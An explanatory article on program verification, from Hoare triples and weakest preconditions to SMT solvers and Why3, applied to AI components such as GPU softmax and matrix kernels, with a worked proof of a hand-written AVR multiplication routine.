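# Proving AI components correct with methods for hand-written machine code, and where those methods stop

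## How program proof works, and what an AI component is made of

Deductive verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which runs the program on a few of its possible inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows. A tool translates the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automated prover. Engineers have applied the method to hand-optimised assembly code, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers extended it to the GPU routines that run neural networks. How much of an AI system it can cover depends on what a proof needs before it can start and on what the system consists of.

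Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the idea to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing wanted programmers to annotate a routine with claims about its variables, so that a checker could verify the claims one at a time rather than grasp the whole routine at once. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made this rigorous for flowcharts. The programmer attaches propositions to the lines between the boxes, and each box then yields a "verification condition", a formula whose truth guarantees that if the proposition on the way in holds, so does the one on the way out. Floyd also noticed that the programmer need only annotate the entrances and one line in each innermost loop, because a machine could fill in the rest and attempt the proof. Today's tools still divide the work between programmer and machine in roughly this way.

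### Preconditions, postconditions and Hoare triples

Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text. The central notation, in its modern form, is the Hoare triple

{P} S {Q}

where S is a piece of code, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. So {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is a true triple, while {x ≥ 0} x := x − 1 {x ≥ 0} is false, since x might start at 0.

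*An Efficient VCGen-based Modular Verification of Relational Properties* (Blatter, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2024) defines the triple in terms of memory states. The triple is valid if, for all states σ and σ′, whenever P holds of σ and running S from σ ends in σ′, Q holds of the pair (σ, σ′). Q needs both states because a specification often compares the result with the input. For example, a specification for swapping two array elements must refer to their old values.

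Under a triple, Q has to hold only if S finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. This weaker guarantee is called partial correctness. Total correctness adds a proof that the program terminates. That proof usually uses a variant, a whole-number quantity that decreases on every pass through a loop and cannot drop below zero.

A function's precondition and postcondition form its contract. The verifier proves once that the function's body meets the contract, then uses only the contract when checking each caller. Some properties, such as monotonicity (x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y)), compare two runs of the same code, but a triple describes only one. Blatter and colleagues call such properties relational and extend the method to several runs at once.

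### Weakest preconditions

Hoare's rules let a person build a proof, but they leave open which intermediate assertions to write down. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, made most of that choice mechanical. For code S and a desired result R, the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. It is "weakest" because every other precondition that does the job implies it. Proving that S takes P to Q then comes down to proving one implication, P ⇒ wp(S, Q), in which no program appears any more. The manual chapter Why3's *The VC Generators* gives the verification condition of a function with parameters x₁, …, xₙ in just this shape:

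∀x₁, …, xₙ, Pre ⇒ WP(body, Post)

For an assignment, wp(x := E, R) is R with E substituted for x. The rule works backwards from the condition that must hold after the assignment. If x ≥ 1 must hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 ≥ 1 must hold before it, which simplifies to x ≥ 0.

A sequence passes the condition back through its statements, last one first: wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R)).

For a branch, each arm must work in the cases that lead to it:

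wp(if B then S₁ else S₂, R) = (B ⇒ wp(S₁, R)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(S₂, R))

Dijkstra's example is a program that sets m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition R requires m to equal one of the two and to be at least as large as both. Substituting x for m in R and simplifying leaves x ≥ y, so the assignment m := x is correct exactly when x ≥ y. By symmetry, m := y is correct exactly when y ≥ x, and at least one of these conditions always holds. Here the calculation both produces the conditions the program tests and shows that they are correct.

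Loops are harder because Dijkstra's exact definition amounts to "there is some number k such that the loop finishes within k passes with R true". An automated prover can do little with this, since k has no bound and the formula grows with k. Practical tools therefore require a loop invariant I, a statement that is true before and after every pass. For a loop "while B do S" with desired result R, three obligations replace the exact formula. In the version used in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025), I must hold when control first reaches the loop, I and B together must imply wp(S, I), and I and ¬B together must imply R. The last two must hold for all values of the variables that the loop changes, because I is the only information the prover has about those variables in the middle of the loop. Facts about variables that the loop doesn't change carry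 over without further proof.

The three obligations are sufficient for correctness but no longer necessary, so a correct program fails to verify if its invariant is poorly chosen.

### From code to proof: division by subtraction

Hoare's own example divides x by y by subtracting y over and over, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

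The variables are whole numbers without an upper limit. The precondition is x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0, and the postcondition is x = r + y·q ∧ 0 ≤ r < y. A suitable invariant is x = r + y·q ∧ r ≥ 0. With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3) before the loop stops, and the invariant is true of all four pairs.

The rules now produce the formulas. Pushing the invariant backwards through q := 0 and then r := x gives the entry condition:

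x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ⇒ x = x + y·0 ∧ x ≥ 0

Pushing it backwards through the loop body replaces q by q + 1 and then r by r − y:

x = r + y·q ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ y ≤ r ⇒ x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1) ∧ r − y ≥ 0

On exit the loop test is false:

x = r + y·q ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ ¬(y ≤ r) ⇒ x = r + y·q ∧ 0 ≤ r < y

The first formula is trivial. In the second, multiplying out (r − y) + y·(q + 1) gives r − y + y·q + y, which is r + y·q again, and r − y ≥ 0 is the loop test rearranged. The third holds because ¬(y ≤ r) is the same as r < y. The loop terminates because each pass lowers the variant, r, by y, which is positive, and the invariant keeps r from going negative.

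Hoare's original theorem has no condition on y. It is true even for y = 0, where the program subtracts zero forever, because the theorem covers only partial correctness.

A person supplied the specification and the invariant, and everything else was routine. Dijkstra made the same distinction, calling the design of a branch reasonably straightforward and the choice of an invariant an "invention". Tools such as Why3 can now infer some invariants, but Why3's default method looks for linear inequalities and can't handle the product y·q in the division example.

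### What the provers return

Verifiers usually prove such formulas with an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, which handles statements about data such as integers, bit strings and arrays. A solver searches for values that make a formula true, so to prove that a formula holds for all values, the verifier submits its negation, as the course slides *Intro to SMT* explain. If the solver reports "unsat", no values make the negation true, and the original formula is proved. If it reports "sat", it also returns values that serve as a counterexample. It may also stop without an answer or run out of time, which is no evidence either way. Common causes are products of unknown integers and nested "for all" statements.

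If the programmer had written y < r instead of y ≤ r as the loop test, the exit condition would fail, and the solver could return x = 5, y = 5, r = 5, q = 0. The bug is real, because the altered program divides 5 by 5 and gets 0 remainder 5.

A counterexample can also mislead. If the test is correct but the invariant omits r ≥ 0, the solver could return x = 4, y = 5, q = 1, r = −1. The arithmetic is correct, since 4 = −1 + 5·1, but the program never reaches that state. The user has to work out whether a counterexample comes from a bug in the program or, as here, from a fault in the annotation.

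Answers also depend on which arithmetic the formulas describe. The inequality x + 1 > x is true for all mathematical integers, but it fails for the largest 32-bit machine integer if adding 1 wraps around. Hoare listed three incompatible conventions for overflow (the operation has no result, it stays at the maximum, or it wraps to zero) and warned that a proof based on one may not hold on a machine that uses another.

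With a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or HOL4, a person or an AI writes the proof, using automation where it helps, and the assistant checks every step against a small set of logical rules. It can express nearly any mathematics, including induction, and a user who gets stuck can add a lemma rather than wait for a search to end. However, writing the proofs is laborious. Nezamabadi and colleagues proved the verification conditions of two small methods by hand in HOL4 but did not attempt two others, a linear search and a summation loop, because the manual approach "does not scale well". They plan to connect an SMT solver.

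### What Why3, Dafny and Boogie add

A verification-condition generator takes the annotated program and computes the formulas that go to the solver. Dafny is a programming language with preconditions, postconditions and invariants built into its syntax, and a verifier that checks them. Amazon Web Services used Dafny to rewrite its authorization engine and prove that the new version behaves like the old one.

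Dafny translates programs into Boogie, a smaller language designed for verification, and the Boogie tool generates the formulas. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) describes the tool's main steps. Boogie cuts each loop at its invariant, so that no cycles remain. It then gives every variable a fresh name at each assignment, which turns an instruction such as x := x + 1 into an equation, x₂ = x₁ + 1. From the result it computes one formula per procedure and sends it to an SMT solver. Several other verifiers also translate into Boogie and use the same steps.

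Why3's *Foreword* describes a platform with its own language, WhyML, which also serves as an intermediate language for verifying C, Java and Ada programs. Other researchers have used it for assembly code. In practice, Why3 differs from Dafny by offering a choice of provers. A user can send the same formula to several automated solvers, then use a proof assistant if they can't prove it.

These generators are large programs and can have bugs. Boogie has more than 30,000 lines of C#, and researchers have found soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier, which are bugs that can let a false claim pass as proved. To address this, Parthasarathy and colleagues made Boogie produce a certificate with each successful run, for a substantial part of its language, and Isabelle then checks the certificate. Nezamabadi and colleagues instead rebuilt the generator for a subset of Dafny and proved it correct in HOL4.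 Both approaches remove the generator from the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system.

### The parts of a running AI system

A chatbot's weights are the numbers that training has set, often many billions of them, stored in a file. The code reads them from memory as data, like any other input, so swapping in a different file changes the system's behaviour without changing the code.

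The weights and the network's architecture together define a mathematical function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, such as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax turns a list of scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that sum to 1 by replacing each zᵢ with exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)). Language models use it to convert their final scores into probabilities for the next word or word fragment.

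Kernels are the short routines that compute this function, usually one numerical operation each, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. (They are unrelated to operating-system kernels.) Dijkstra's maximum program with y fixed at 0 computes ReLU for a single number. A GPU kernel does this for millions of numbers, dividing the work among thousands of threads that share memory. Many different kernels can implement the same mathematical function, but their results may differ slightly because they add terms in different orders or store numbers in fewer bits.

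Programmers write most kernels in a higher-level language, and a compiler turns them into instructions for the chip. On NVIDIA hardware, most code passes through PTX, a documented assembly-like language, before it is translated into machine code. The hardware also has its own rules for rounding and for the order in which one thread's writes to memory become visible to other threads. Hoare wrote in 1969 that the program, its compiler and the computer's hardware would each have to be proved correct before confidence in the results could be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

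Ordinary software surrounds all this. It splits the user's text into fragments, converts each fragment to a number, groups requests to keep the GPU busy, and launches the kernels in order. It also uses the softmax probabilities to pick each next fragment and, in agent systems, carries out the commands in the model's output.

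## Choosing a component and stating what it must do

The sentence "we verified this AI system" can mean very different things. If the system is a language model running on a GPU, its engineers might be making any of three claims:

- the kernel claim: the softmax kernel computes softmax;
- the program claim: the whole program computes the function that the architecture and the weights define;
- the task claim: the network does its task well, for instance by answering questions correctly.

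Each claim needs a different specification, and only the kernel claim and the program claim have one ready to hand.

For softmax the specification is a one-line formula, and the code may look nothing like it. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, compare two versions. The plain one stores every exponential in shared memory, waits for all threads to finish, and adds them up. The other comes from FlashAttention, a fast way of computing a language model's attention layers. It reads the scores one at a time, keeping a running maximum m and a running total d. When a new score v arrives, it sets m′ to the larger of m and v and replaces the total by

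d · exp(m − m′) + exp(v − m′)

At the end, the code outputs exp(zᵢ − m) / d for each score zᵢ. Over the real numbers this equals softmax, because the numerator and every term of the sum d contain the factor exp(−m), which cancels. The softmax formula includes no threads or running maximum, so someone who hasn't seen the code can write it.

For the program claim, the specification is the model's own description, which lists its layers and operations and the order in which they feed each other. A trusted implementation can serve as the specification instead. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers, a library of reference implementations, with the same models in vLLM, a library built for speed. vLLM may store a weight matrix transposed, or fuse several operations into one kernel. Mistakes in such rearrangements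 usually produce wrong numbers without a crash. The paper's tool, Emerge, detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new issues that developers later confirmed. Its finding that two implementations are equivalent is not a full proof, because it uses an SMT solver where it can but only tests vLLM's fused attention kernel on random inputs. Proofs of the kernel claim could replace some of those tests.

The task claim has no such description to start from. Aviation engineers already treat it separately from the program claim. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) follows ED-324, an aviation standard that was then still a draft. The standard splits the work into designing a trained model and reproducing it on the aircraft's hardware. The paper uses f for the function the network is supposed to learn, f₁ for the function the trained model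 computes, and f₂ for the function the deployed software computes. It calls f "unknown" because the designers have its values only for the samples in a dataset. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) gives the goal of the reproduction step as "semantics preservation" of the trained model, which is the program claim.

A simple inequality connects the two steps. Taking the largest error over the dataset,

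max |f − f₂| ≤ max |f − f₁| + max |f₁ − f₂|

If the designers accept an error of 1.0 and the trained model is off by at most 0.8, the deployed software may differ from the trained model by up to 0.2. A proof could in principle bound this difference, |f₁ − f₂|, for every input. But the trained model's own error, |f − f₁|, is measured only on samples, and no proof about the software extends that measurement to other inputs.

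The program claim must also specify how exact the match must be. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number formats and overflow behavior. The third also fixes the order of the elementary operations and the approximations used for functions such as exp. The fourth also assigns the operations to hardware units and fixes the rounding, so that the results agree bit for bit. More detail leaves less room for discrepancies but takes more work to achieve.

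### The weights are an input

Because the weights are data, a specification can treat them as one more input. Write W for the weights, x for the other input and F for the function that the architecture defines. With matrix multiplication as the kernel, the three claims then have these forms:

- kernel claim: for all W and x, kernel(W, x) = W·x
- program claim: for all W and x, program(W, x) = F(W, x)
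- task claim: for all x, F(W₀, x) is a good answer to x

Here W₀ is one particular set of trained weights, whereas the kernel and program claims must hold for every possible value of W. A proof of either claim therefore still applies after the developers retrain the network and load a new weights file.

Under the definition of correctness in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026), a kernel must produce the specified output for all initial memory contents that meet the preconditions. Volta, the equivalence checker that Driscoll and colleagues built, gets the same generality by replacing each number in the input arrays with a symbol and running the code on the symbols.

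The new weights must still satisfy the precondition, which usually fixes their number format and the dimensions of the matrix, so a wider layer may need a new proof. The weights must also remain data, because if a compiler builds them into the instructions as constants, each retrained network is a new program.

A verified kernel multiplies correctly by any weights, random or trained, so the proof doesn't show whether the weights are any good. A proof of the task claim would have to be about W₀ itself, and it would no longer apply once training changed W₀.

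### Four tests for a component

Proof has worked well on assembly code, under favourable conditions. Schoolderman, in *Verifying Branch-Free Assembly Code in Why3*, proved hand-optimised multiplication routines for an 8-bit microcontroller. The routines work on integers of fixed size and contain no branches, and their specification is ordinary multiplication. From such cases one can draw four tests to apply before starting a proof:

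1. Fixed code: after the next update to the system, will this component still consist of the same instructions?
2. Bounded state: can someone say, before the code runs, how much memory it will use and how many passes each loop will make?
3. Data independence: given two inputs of the same size but with different contents, does the code execute the same instructions in the same order and use the same memory addresses?
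4. Short, independent specification: could someone who has never seen the code write down, in a few lines, what the correct output is?

Whether a component's code is fixed matters mostly because of the time it takes to redo the proof after a change. Volta finishes each of its benchmarks in under three minutes, so rerunning it is quick, while a proof written by hand may take days to repair.

Bounded state spares the user from finding loop invariants. If a loop makes exactly 64 passes, a tool can write the body out 64 times and treat the result as straight-line code. A loop of unknown length, as in Hoare's division program, still needs an invariant. Bounded code can still be hard to verify if it is long. *Efficient Verification of Optimized Code* (2020), which extended Schoolderman's approach to larger cryptographic routines, warns that in assembly of that size "it is easy to lose sight" of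 the goal of the proof. It addressed this by splitting the code into blocks and adding annotations.

### How often GPU code is independent of its data

Branches that depend on data multiply the cases a proof must cover. Twenty two-way branches in a row, for example, can give about a million paths. Addresses that depend on data can cause data races, in which two threads access the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes. *Sound and Partially-Complete Static Analysis of Data-Races in GPU Programs*, by Liew, Cogumbreiro and Lange, gives the example of a particle simulation in which each thread reads a position from an array and writes its result to that position. If two entries of the array are equal, two threads write to the same place, so whether a race happens depends entirely on the array's contents.

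Programmers often avoid both kinds of dependence for reasons unrelated to proof. Schoolderman notes that cryptographic code must not branch on its input, because an attacker could learn secrets from the running time. GPU programmers want regular memory access because it is fast. Some code that appears to depend on data also passes the test. In a language model, attention often excludes all later positions, but the branch that does this depends only on a position's index, not on the scores.

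Driscoll and colleagues cite two surveys to show that their restriction is realistic. Liew and colleagues classified 2,770 GPU kernels and found that in 59.5% neither control flow nor addresses depended on data. Only addresses did in another 8.8%, only control flow did in 8.4%, and both did in 23.2%. Driscoll and colleagues report that the older survey, in *Verifying GPU Kernels By Test Amplification* (Leung, Gupta and colleagues, 2012), found that threads made the same memory accesses for all inputs in 52 of 76 programs (68%) from NVIDIA's CUDA development kit.

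The 59.5% is probably too low for GPU code in general. Liew and colleagues' tool counts a kernel as dependent whenever it loses track of a relevant value, which can happen just because a third-party file is missing. They think this partly explains why 58.2% of the 2,544 kernels they collected from GitHub in July 2022 passed, compared with 74.8% of the 226 kernels in an established benchmark.

Neither survey measured AI kernels in particular. Driscoll and colleagues argue instead from how these kernels work, saying that in matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, array sizes are fixed in advance and determine both the loop bounds and the addresses. That seems right for these operations, but it doesn't apply to everything else a model runs.

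### Writing the specification

A specification copied from the code repeats the code's mistakes, so the test requires someone who has never seen the code. Where a full specification is too hard to write or prove, a narrower one may be enough. GPUVerify, a tool from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, is designed to prove only that a kernel has no data races, so a kernel it verifies can still compute the wrong function. One of its developers recalls in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that the team chose this property so that the tool could be highly automatic. The tool still suffered from the fragility of SMT-based proof.

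Preconditions need as much care as the formula for the output. Cogumbreiro and Lange studied 191 GPU programs without data races and found that 98% needed a specific arrangement of threads before a tool could analyse them, and 27% needed further assumptions from the user. A plain softmax kernel, for example, may be correct only if there is exactly one thread per score and the output array does not overlap the input array.

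Leaving out such a condition can make good code look faulty. Liew and colleagues found undocumented races in 10 kernels of the established benchmark, but in 7 of them the cause was a wrong or missing precondition. A self-contradictory precondition is more dangerous, because no launch of the kernel can satisfy it, so any postcondition holds trivially. For each kernel they prove, Koska and colleagues guard against this by giving a concrete launch that meets its preconditions.

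### Six components compared

The table applies the four tests to six components. For the trained controller and the language model, the component is the network together with its weights, because the task claim is about both.

| Component | Fixed code? | Bounded state? | Independent of data? | Short, independent specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax kernel | Yes | Yes, for a fixed number of scores | Yes | Yes, one formula |
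| 8-bit matrix routine | Yes | Yes, for fixed dimensions | Yes, unless it skips zeros | Yes, with a rule for overflow |
| Tokenizer | Yes, if the vocabulary is data | Only with a limit on text length | No | In part |
| Sampling routine | Yes | Yes, for a fixed vocabulary | Usually not | Yes, if the random number is an input |
| Small trained controller | No, retraining changes it | Yes | Mostly | For some safety rules, not for the task |
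| Large language model | No, retraining changes it | Only with a limit on text length | In part | No |

A tokenizer splits text into numbered fragments. For many tokenizers, a specification can require that joining the fragments gives back the original text. This property is short and independent of the code, but a tokenizer that split everything into single characters would also satisfy it. A complete specification must include the rules for which fragments to merge and in what order, so it resembles a simple reference program. The code also branches on almost every character. Tools such as Dafny can handle such branching, but someone must supply the invariants.

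The sampling routine picks the next fragment at random according to the softmax probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Treating the random number u, with 0 ≤ u < 1, as an input makes the routine an ordinary function that returns the smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ > u. The specification must also cover the case where rounding leaves the total at or slightly below u, so no such k exists.

Many samplers first select or sort the most probable fragments, and the result of each comparison decides what the code does next. Driscoll and colleagues say that Volta cannot check such kernels. Code that branches this way can still be proved correct, but the proof can be long. Koska and colleagues verified a small mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each fragment to one of two subnetworks depending on its scores. The code has 120 instructions and the proof has 5,722 lines.

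The controller could be a network with a few hundred weights that turns sensor readings into a steering command. Its size doesn't prevent a proof, and it performs nearly the same arithmetic on every reading. An engineer can write down a rule such as "never steer towards an obstacle closer than five metres", although no comparable formula exists for steering well. Tools built for neural networks can try to prove that the controller follows the rule with one particular set of weights.

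Even such partial rules are hard to state for a large language model, because its inputs and outputs are free text. The model also takes each fragment it produces as further input, and the number of passes depends on when it produces a marker that ends the answer. The softmax kernels and matrix routines inside it still pass all four tests.

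## Proving a hand-written assembly routine correct

Multiplying two whole numbers passes all four tests, and it is difficult to program on a small enough processor. The AVR is an 8-bit microcontroller that can multiply only single bytes, so a program must assemble larger products from many small ones. Hutter and Schwabe wrote such routines by hand as building blocks for cryptography. The routines held the speed records for the chip in 2017, when Schoolderman published a proof that they were correct. Exhaustive testing is infeasible because even two 32-bit inputs allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, and random tests tend to miss bugs that only rare inputs trigger.

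### Modelling the processor

The AVR has 32 registers, R0 to R31, each holding one byte. Most instructions take two registers and overwrite the first with the result. The multiply instruction, MUL, instead puts the low byte of its product in R0 and the high byte in R1. A one-bit carry flag records whether an addition overflowed, so the next instruction can add the carry to the next byte.

Schoolderman's Why3 model represents the registers as a map from register numbers to integers, with the invariant that every value lies between 0 and 255. Memory and the stack are two more maps of the same kind. The carry flag is a Boolean variable that counts as 1 or 0 in formulas. Each instruction becomes a small function with a contract, so translating a routine means replacing each line of assembly with a function call. Why3 then computes weakest preconditions for these calls as it would for any other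 program.

The contract for ADD, which adds register s to register d, consists of two equations. Here d′ and c′ are the new values of the register and the carry flag, and div is division without remainder:

d′ = (d + s) mod 256

c′ = (d + s) div 256

Adding 100 to 200, for example, leaves 44 in the register and sets the carry to 1. Together the equations imply

256·c′ + d′ = d + s

so no information is lost, and solvers handle linear equations like this one well. The instruction ADC ("add with carry") satisfies the same equation with the old carry c added on the right.

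To describe numbers wider than a byte, the model defines uint(n, b) as the number stored in the n registers starting at b, lowest byte first. For example, uint(2, R2) = R2 + 256·R3. Solvers work better with explicit expressions like this than with a general sum over n bytes, so Why3 expands each uint before sending a formula to a solver.

Schoolderman also tried modelling the registers as strings of bits, which several solvers support directly. Every formula then needed conversions from bits to integers, which made the solvers less effective.

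### Checking the model

A proof about the model applies to the chip only if the model's ADD behaves like the chip's ADD. The AVR manual has no div or mod in its definition. It gives the new carry in terms of the top bits of the two operands and of the result, d₇, s₇ and d′₇:

c′ = (d₇ ∧ s₇) ∨ (s₇ ∧ ¬d′₇) ∨ (¬d′₇ ∧ d₇)

In the example, 200 has top bit 1, while 100 and the result 44 have top bit 0, so the last term is true and the carry is 1.

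Schoolderman wrote the body of the ADD function to follow the manual bit by bit, kept the div and mod equations as its contract, and used Why3 to prove that the body meets the contract. The solver CVC4 proved the carry equation in less than a minute. In later proofs, the provers use only the contract, whose equations suit arithmetic reasoning, and a human reviewer can compare the body with the manual line by line.

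Giving every instruction a body also guards against impossible contracts. Without a body, Why3 would assume that the contract holds, even if it said that a one-byte register contains 256 after the instruction runs. Any property can be proved from an impossible contract, so proofs that relied on it would be worthless.

*Efficient Verification of Optimized Code* later applied this check to a larger set of instructions. It revealed a mistake in online documentation for SUBI, an instruction that subtracts a constant. The check still assumes that the manual describes the real chip correctly. Schoolderman considered turning the model into a simulator and testing it against a reference implementation, but the version of Why3 at the time couldn't convert functions that use bit strings into runnable code.

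### Leaving things out

The model covers only what the multiplication routines use, an approach known as underspecification. It includes their instructions and two of the chip's eight flags, the carry flag and the T flag. The T flag can hold one bit for later use. On a real AVR the registers also have memory addresses, so a load or store could reach them, but the model keeps registers and memory separate. It also assumes that the stack has enough room and doesn't overlap other data, and that the caller supplies valid addresses.

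Some of these omissions are safer than others. Leaving out an unused flag can't make a proof wrong, because code that reads the flag has no translation into the model. But the stack assumptions could be false on a real chip without any proof failing, so someone has to check them separately.

### Thirteen instructions in full

The smallest routine multiplies two 16-bit numbers, A and B. Write a₀ and a₁ for the low and high bytes of A, and b₀ and b₁ for those of B. Then

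A·B = 2¹⁶·a₁b₁ + 2⁸·(a₀b₁ + a₁b₀) + a₀b₀

At the start, R2 and R3 hold a₀ and a₁, and R7 and R8 hold b₀ and b₁. The result goes into R12 to R15.

| Step | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLR R23 | sets R23 to 0 |
| 2 | MUL R3, R8 | puts a₁b₁ in R0 and R1 |
| 3 | MOVW R14, R0 | copies it to R14 and R15 |
| 4 | MUL R2, R7 | puts a₀b₀ in R0 and R1 |
| 5 | MOVW R12, R0 | copies it to R12 and R13 |
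| 6 | MUL R2, R8 | puts a₀b₁ in R0 and R1 |
| 7 | ADD R13, R0 | adds its low byte |
| 8 | ADC R14, R1 | adds its high byte and the carry |
| 9 | ADC R15, R23 | adds only the carry, since R23 is 0 |
| 10 | MUL R3, R7 | puts a₁b₀ in R0 and R1 |
| 11 | ADD R13, R0 | adds its low byte |
| 12 | ADC R14, R1 | adds its high byte and the carry |
| 13 | ADC R15, R23 | adds only the carry |

The postcondition is uint(4, R12) = A·B, where A and B are the values the input registers held at the start.

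Let V be the number in the four result registers. After step 5, V = 2¹⁶·a₁b₁ + a₀b₀, so the two middle products are still missing. Steps 7 to 9 add the first of them. Their contracts give three equations, with c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the carries they produce:

256·c₁ + R13′ = R13 + R0

256·c₂ + R14′ = R14 + R1 + c₁

256·c₃ + R15′ = R15 + c₂

Multiplying these by 2⁸, 2¹⁶ and 2²⁴ and adding them up makes c₁ and c₂ cancel. Since R0 + 256·R1 is the product a₀b₁, what remains is

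2³²·c₃ + V′ = V + 2⁸·a₀b₁

The new value V′ is therefore correct exactly when c₃ = 0. If c₃ were 1, the chip would lose that carry and the result would be too small by 2³².

A local argument is enough for step 9. The largest product of two bytes is 255·255 = 65,025, which is 254·256 + 1, so R15 holds at most 254 after step 3. Adding a carry of 1 gives at most 255, which still fits in the register.

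The same argument fails for step 13, because it shows only that R15 is at most 255 after step 9. The proof needs a bound on the full product A·B instead. The equation for steps 11 to 13 is 2³²·c₃ + V′ = A·B, and A·B is at most 65,535² = 4,294,836,225, which is less than 2³² = 4,294,967,296. Since V′ can't be negative, c₃ must be 0.

A person sees at once that the product of two 16-bit numbers fits in 32 bits, but an SMT solver has to derive it from products of unknowns, which solvers handle badly. Schoolderman first tried to help by inserting assertions between the instructions, and on longer routines this took a great many of them. One lemma replaced them all: if every entry of a map m lies between 0 and 255, then for all i and j

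0 ≤ m[i]·m[j] ≤ 255·255

With this bound, a solver can treat each of the four byte products as a single unknown between 0 and 65,025. It then needs only linear arithmetic to find the largest possible total, 65,025·(2¹⁶ + 2·2⁸ + 1), which equals 65,535². The prover Alt-Ergo proved the lemma instantly, and CVC4 then proved the whole routine in under a second with no assertions inside it. The same lemma was enough for all the longer routines of this type, up to 48 bits.

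If all four input bytes are 255, the largest possible value, registers R12 to R15 hold 1, 254, 1 and 254 after step 5. After step 9 they hold 1, 255, 255 and 254, and after step 13 they hold 1, 0, 254 and 255, which together represent 65,535². Step 13 adds a carry to the 254 in R15, giving 255, the most the register can hold.

Much of computer arithmetic involves bounding intermediate values to rule out overflow. In *Learning about Computer Arithmetic by Formally Verifying It*, Harrison (2025) describes doing this for cryptographic integers at Amazon and, earlier, for floating-point operations at Intel, where the bounds show that results stay finite.

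### Splitting a long routine

The method so far is the one taught in school: multiply every digit by every other and add up the results. From 48 bits on, Karatsuba's method is faster on the AVR. It cuts each number into a high and a low half of k bits, A = 2ᵏ·Aₕ + Aₗ and B = 2ᵏ·Bₕ + Bₗ, and needs three half-size multiplications instead of four:

L = Aₗ·Bₗ, H = Aₕ·Bₕ, M = |Aₗ − Aₕ|·|Bₗ − Bₕ|

A·B = L + 2ᵏ·(L + H ∓ M) + 2²ᵏ·H

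M is subtracted if the two differences have the same sign, and added otherwise. With decimal digits in place of bits, 47·32 gives L = 7·2 = 14, H = 4·3 = 12 and M = 3·1 = 3. The differences 7 − 4 and 2 − 3 have opposite signs, so M is added and the result is 14 + 10·(14 + 12 + 3) + 100·12 = 1,504.

The routines range from 169 to 611 lines, too long to give to a solver in one piece. Schoolderman divided each of them into seven blocks, following the comments in the original source code:

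1. Compute L.
2. Compute |Aₗ − Aₕ| and |Bₗ − Bₕ|.
3. Compute H and add it to L, shifted by k bits, which gives L + 2ᵏ·H.
4. Compute M.
5. Add a shifted copy of the value from step 3 to itself, which gives L + 2ᵏ·(L + H) + 2²ᵏ·H, and prepare the sign of M.
6. Negate M if necessary.
7. Add the result, shifted by k bits, to the value from step 5.

Each step is an "abstract block" in Why3, a group of instructions with its own postconditions. Why3 proves that the instructions meet the postconditions and then hides the instructions from every later proof. Step 2 of the 64-bit routine takes 28 instructions, but later proofs can use only its postconditions: four registers hold |Aₗ − Aₕ|, four others hold |Bₗ − Bₕ|, and the T flag shows whether the differences have the same sign. Hiding the instructions helps because provers slow down when a formula contains irrelevant facts.

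Splitting the routine into blocks relies on knowing what the programmers intended. Schoolderman expected useful blocks to be much harder to find in the output of an optimising compiler. A trained network has no commented steps, which is one reason it is hard to split this way.

### Ghost registers

If the registers are modeled as one object, an abstract block hides which of them it changes. When a block changes R2, a prover outside the block can derive only that the register file has changed, so the user must add assertions that the other 31 registers still hold their old values.

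Modelling every register as a separate variable would solve this, since Why3 tracks which variables a block modifies. But then functions such as uint, which find a register by its number, would no longer work.

Schoolderman kept the map and added a second copy of the registers as 32 separate "ghost" variables. Ghost code exists only for the proof, and Why3 ensures that it can't affect what the program computes. At the end of each block, the ghost code updates the variables for the registers that the block changed, and a postcondition requires the two copies to agree. Why3 can then infer that the other ghost variables, and therefore the other registers, are unchanged. This halved the number of assertions the user had to write.

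### Negating a number without a branch

Step 6 must negate M for some inputs and leave it alone for others. Since the routine must not branch on its data, it computes a byte w, called a mask, that is either 0 or 255. It then replaces each byte x by

(x ⊕ w) − w

where ⊕ is exclusive or, which flips those bits of x where w has a 1. If w = 0, nothing changes. If w = 255, the first operation flips every bit, and subtracting 255 from a byte has the same effect as adding 1. Flipping all the bits and adding 1 is the standard way to negate a binary number. For x = 5 the flipped byte is 250, and adding 1 gives 251, which represents −5 because 251 + 5 = 256. For longer numbers, the subtraction passes a borrow from byte to byte.

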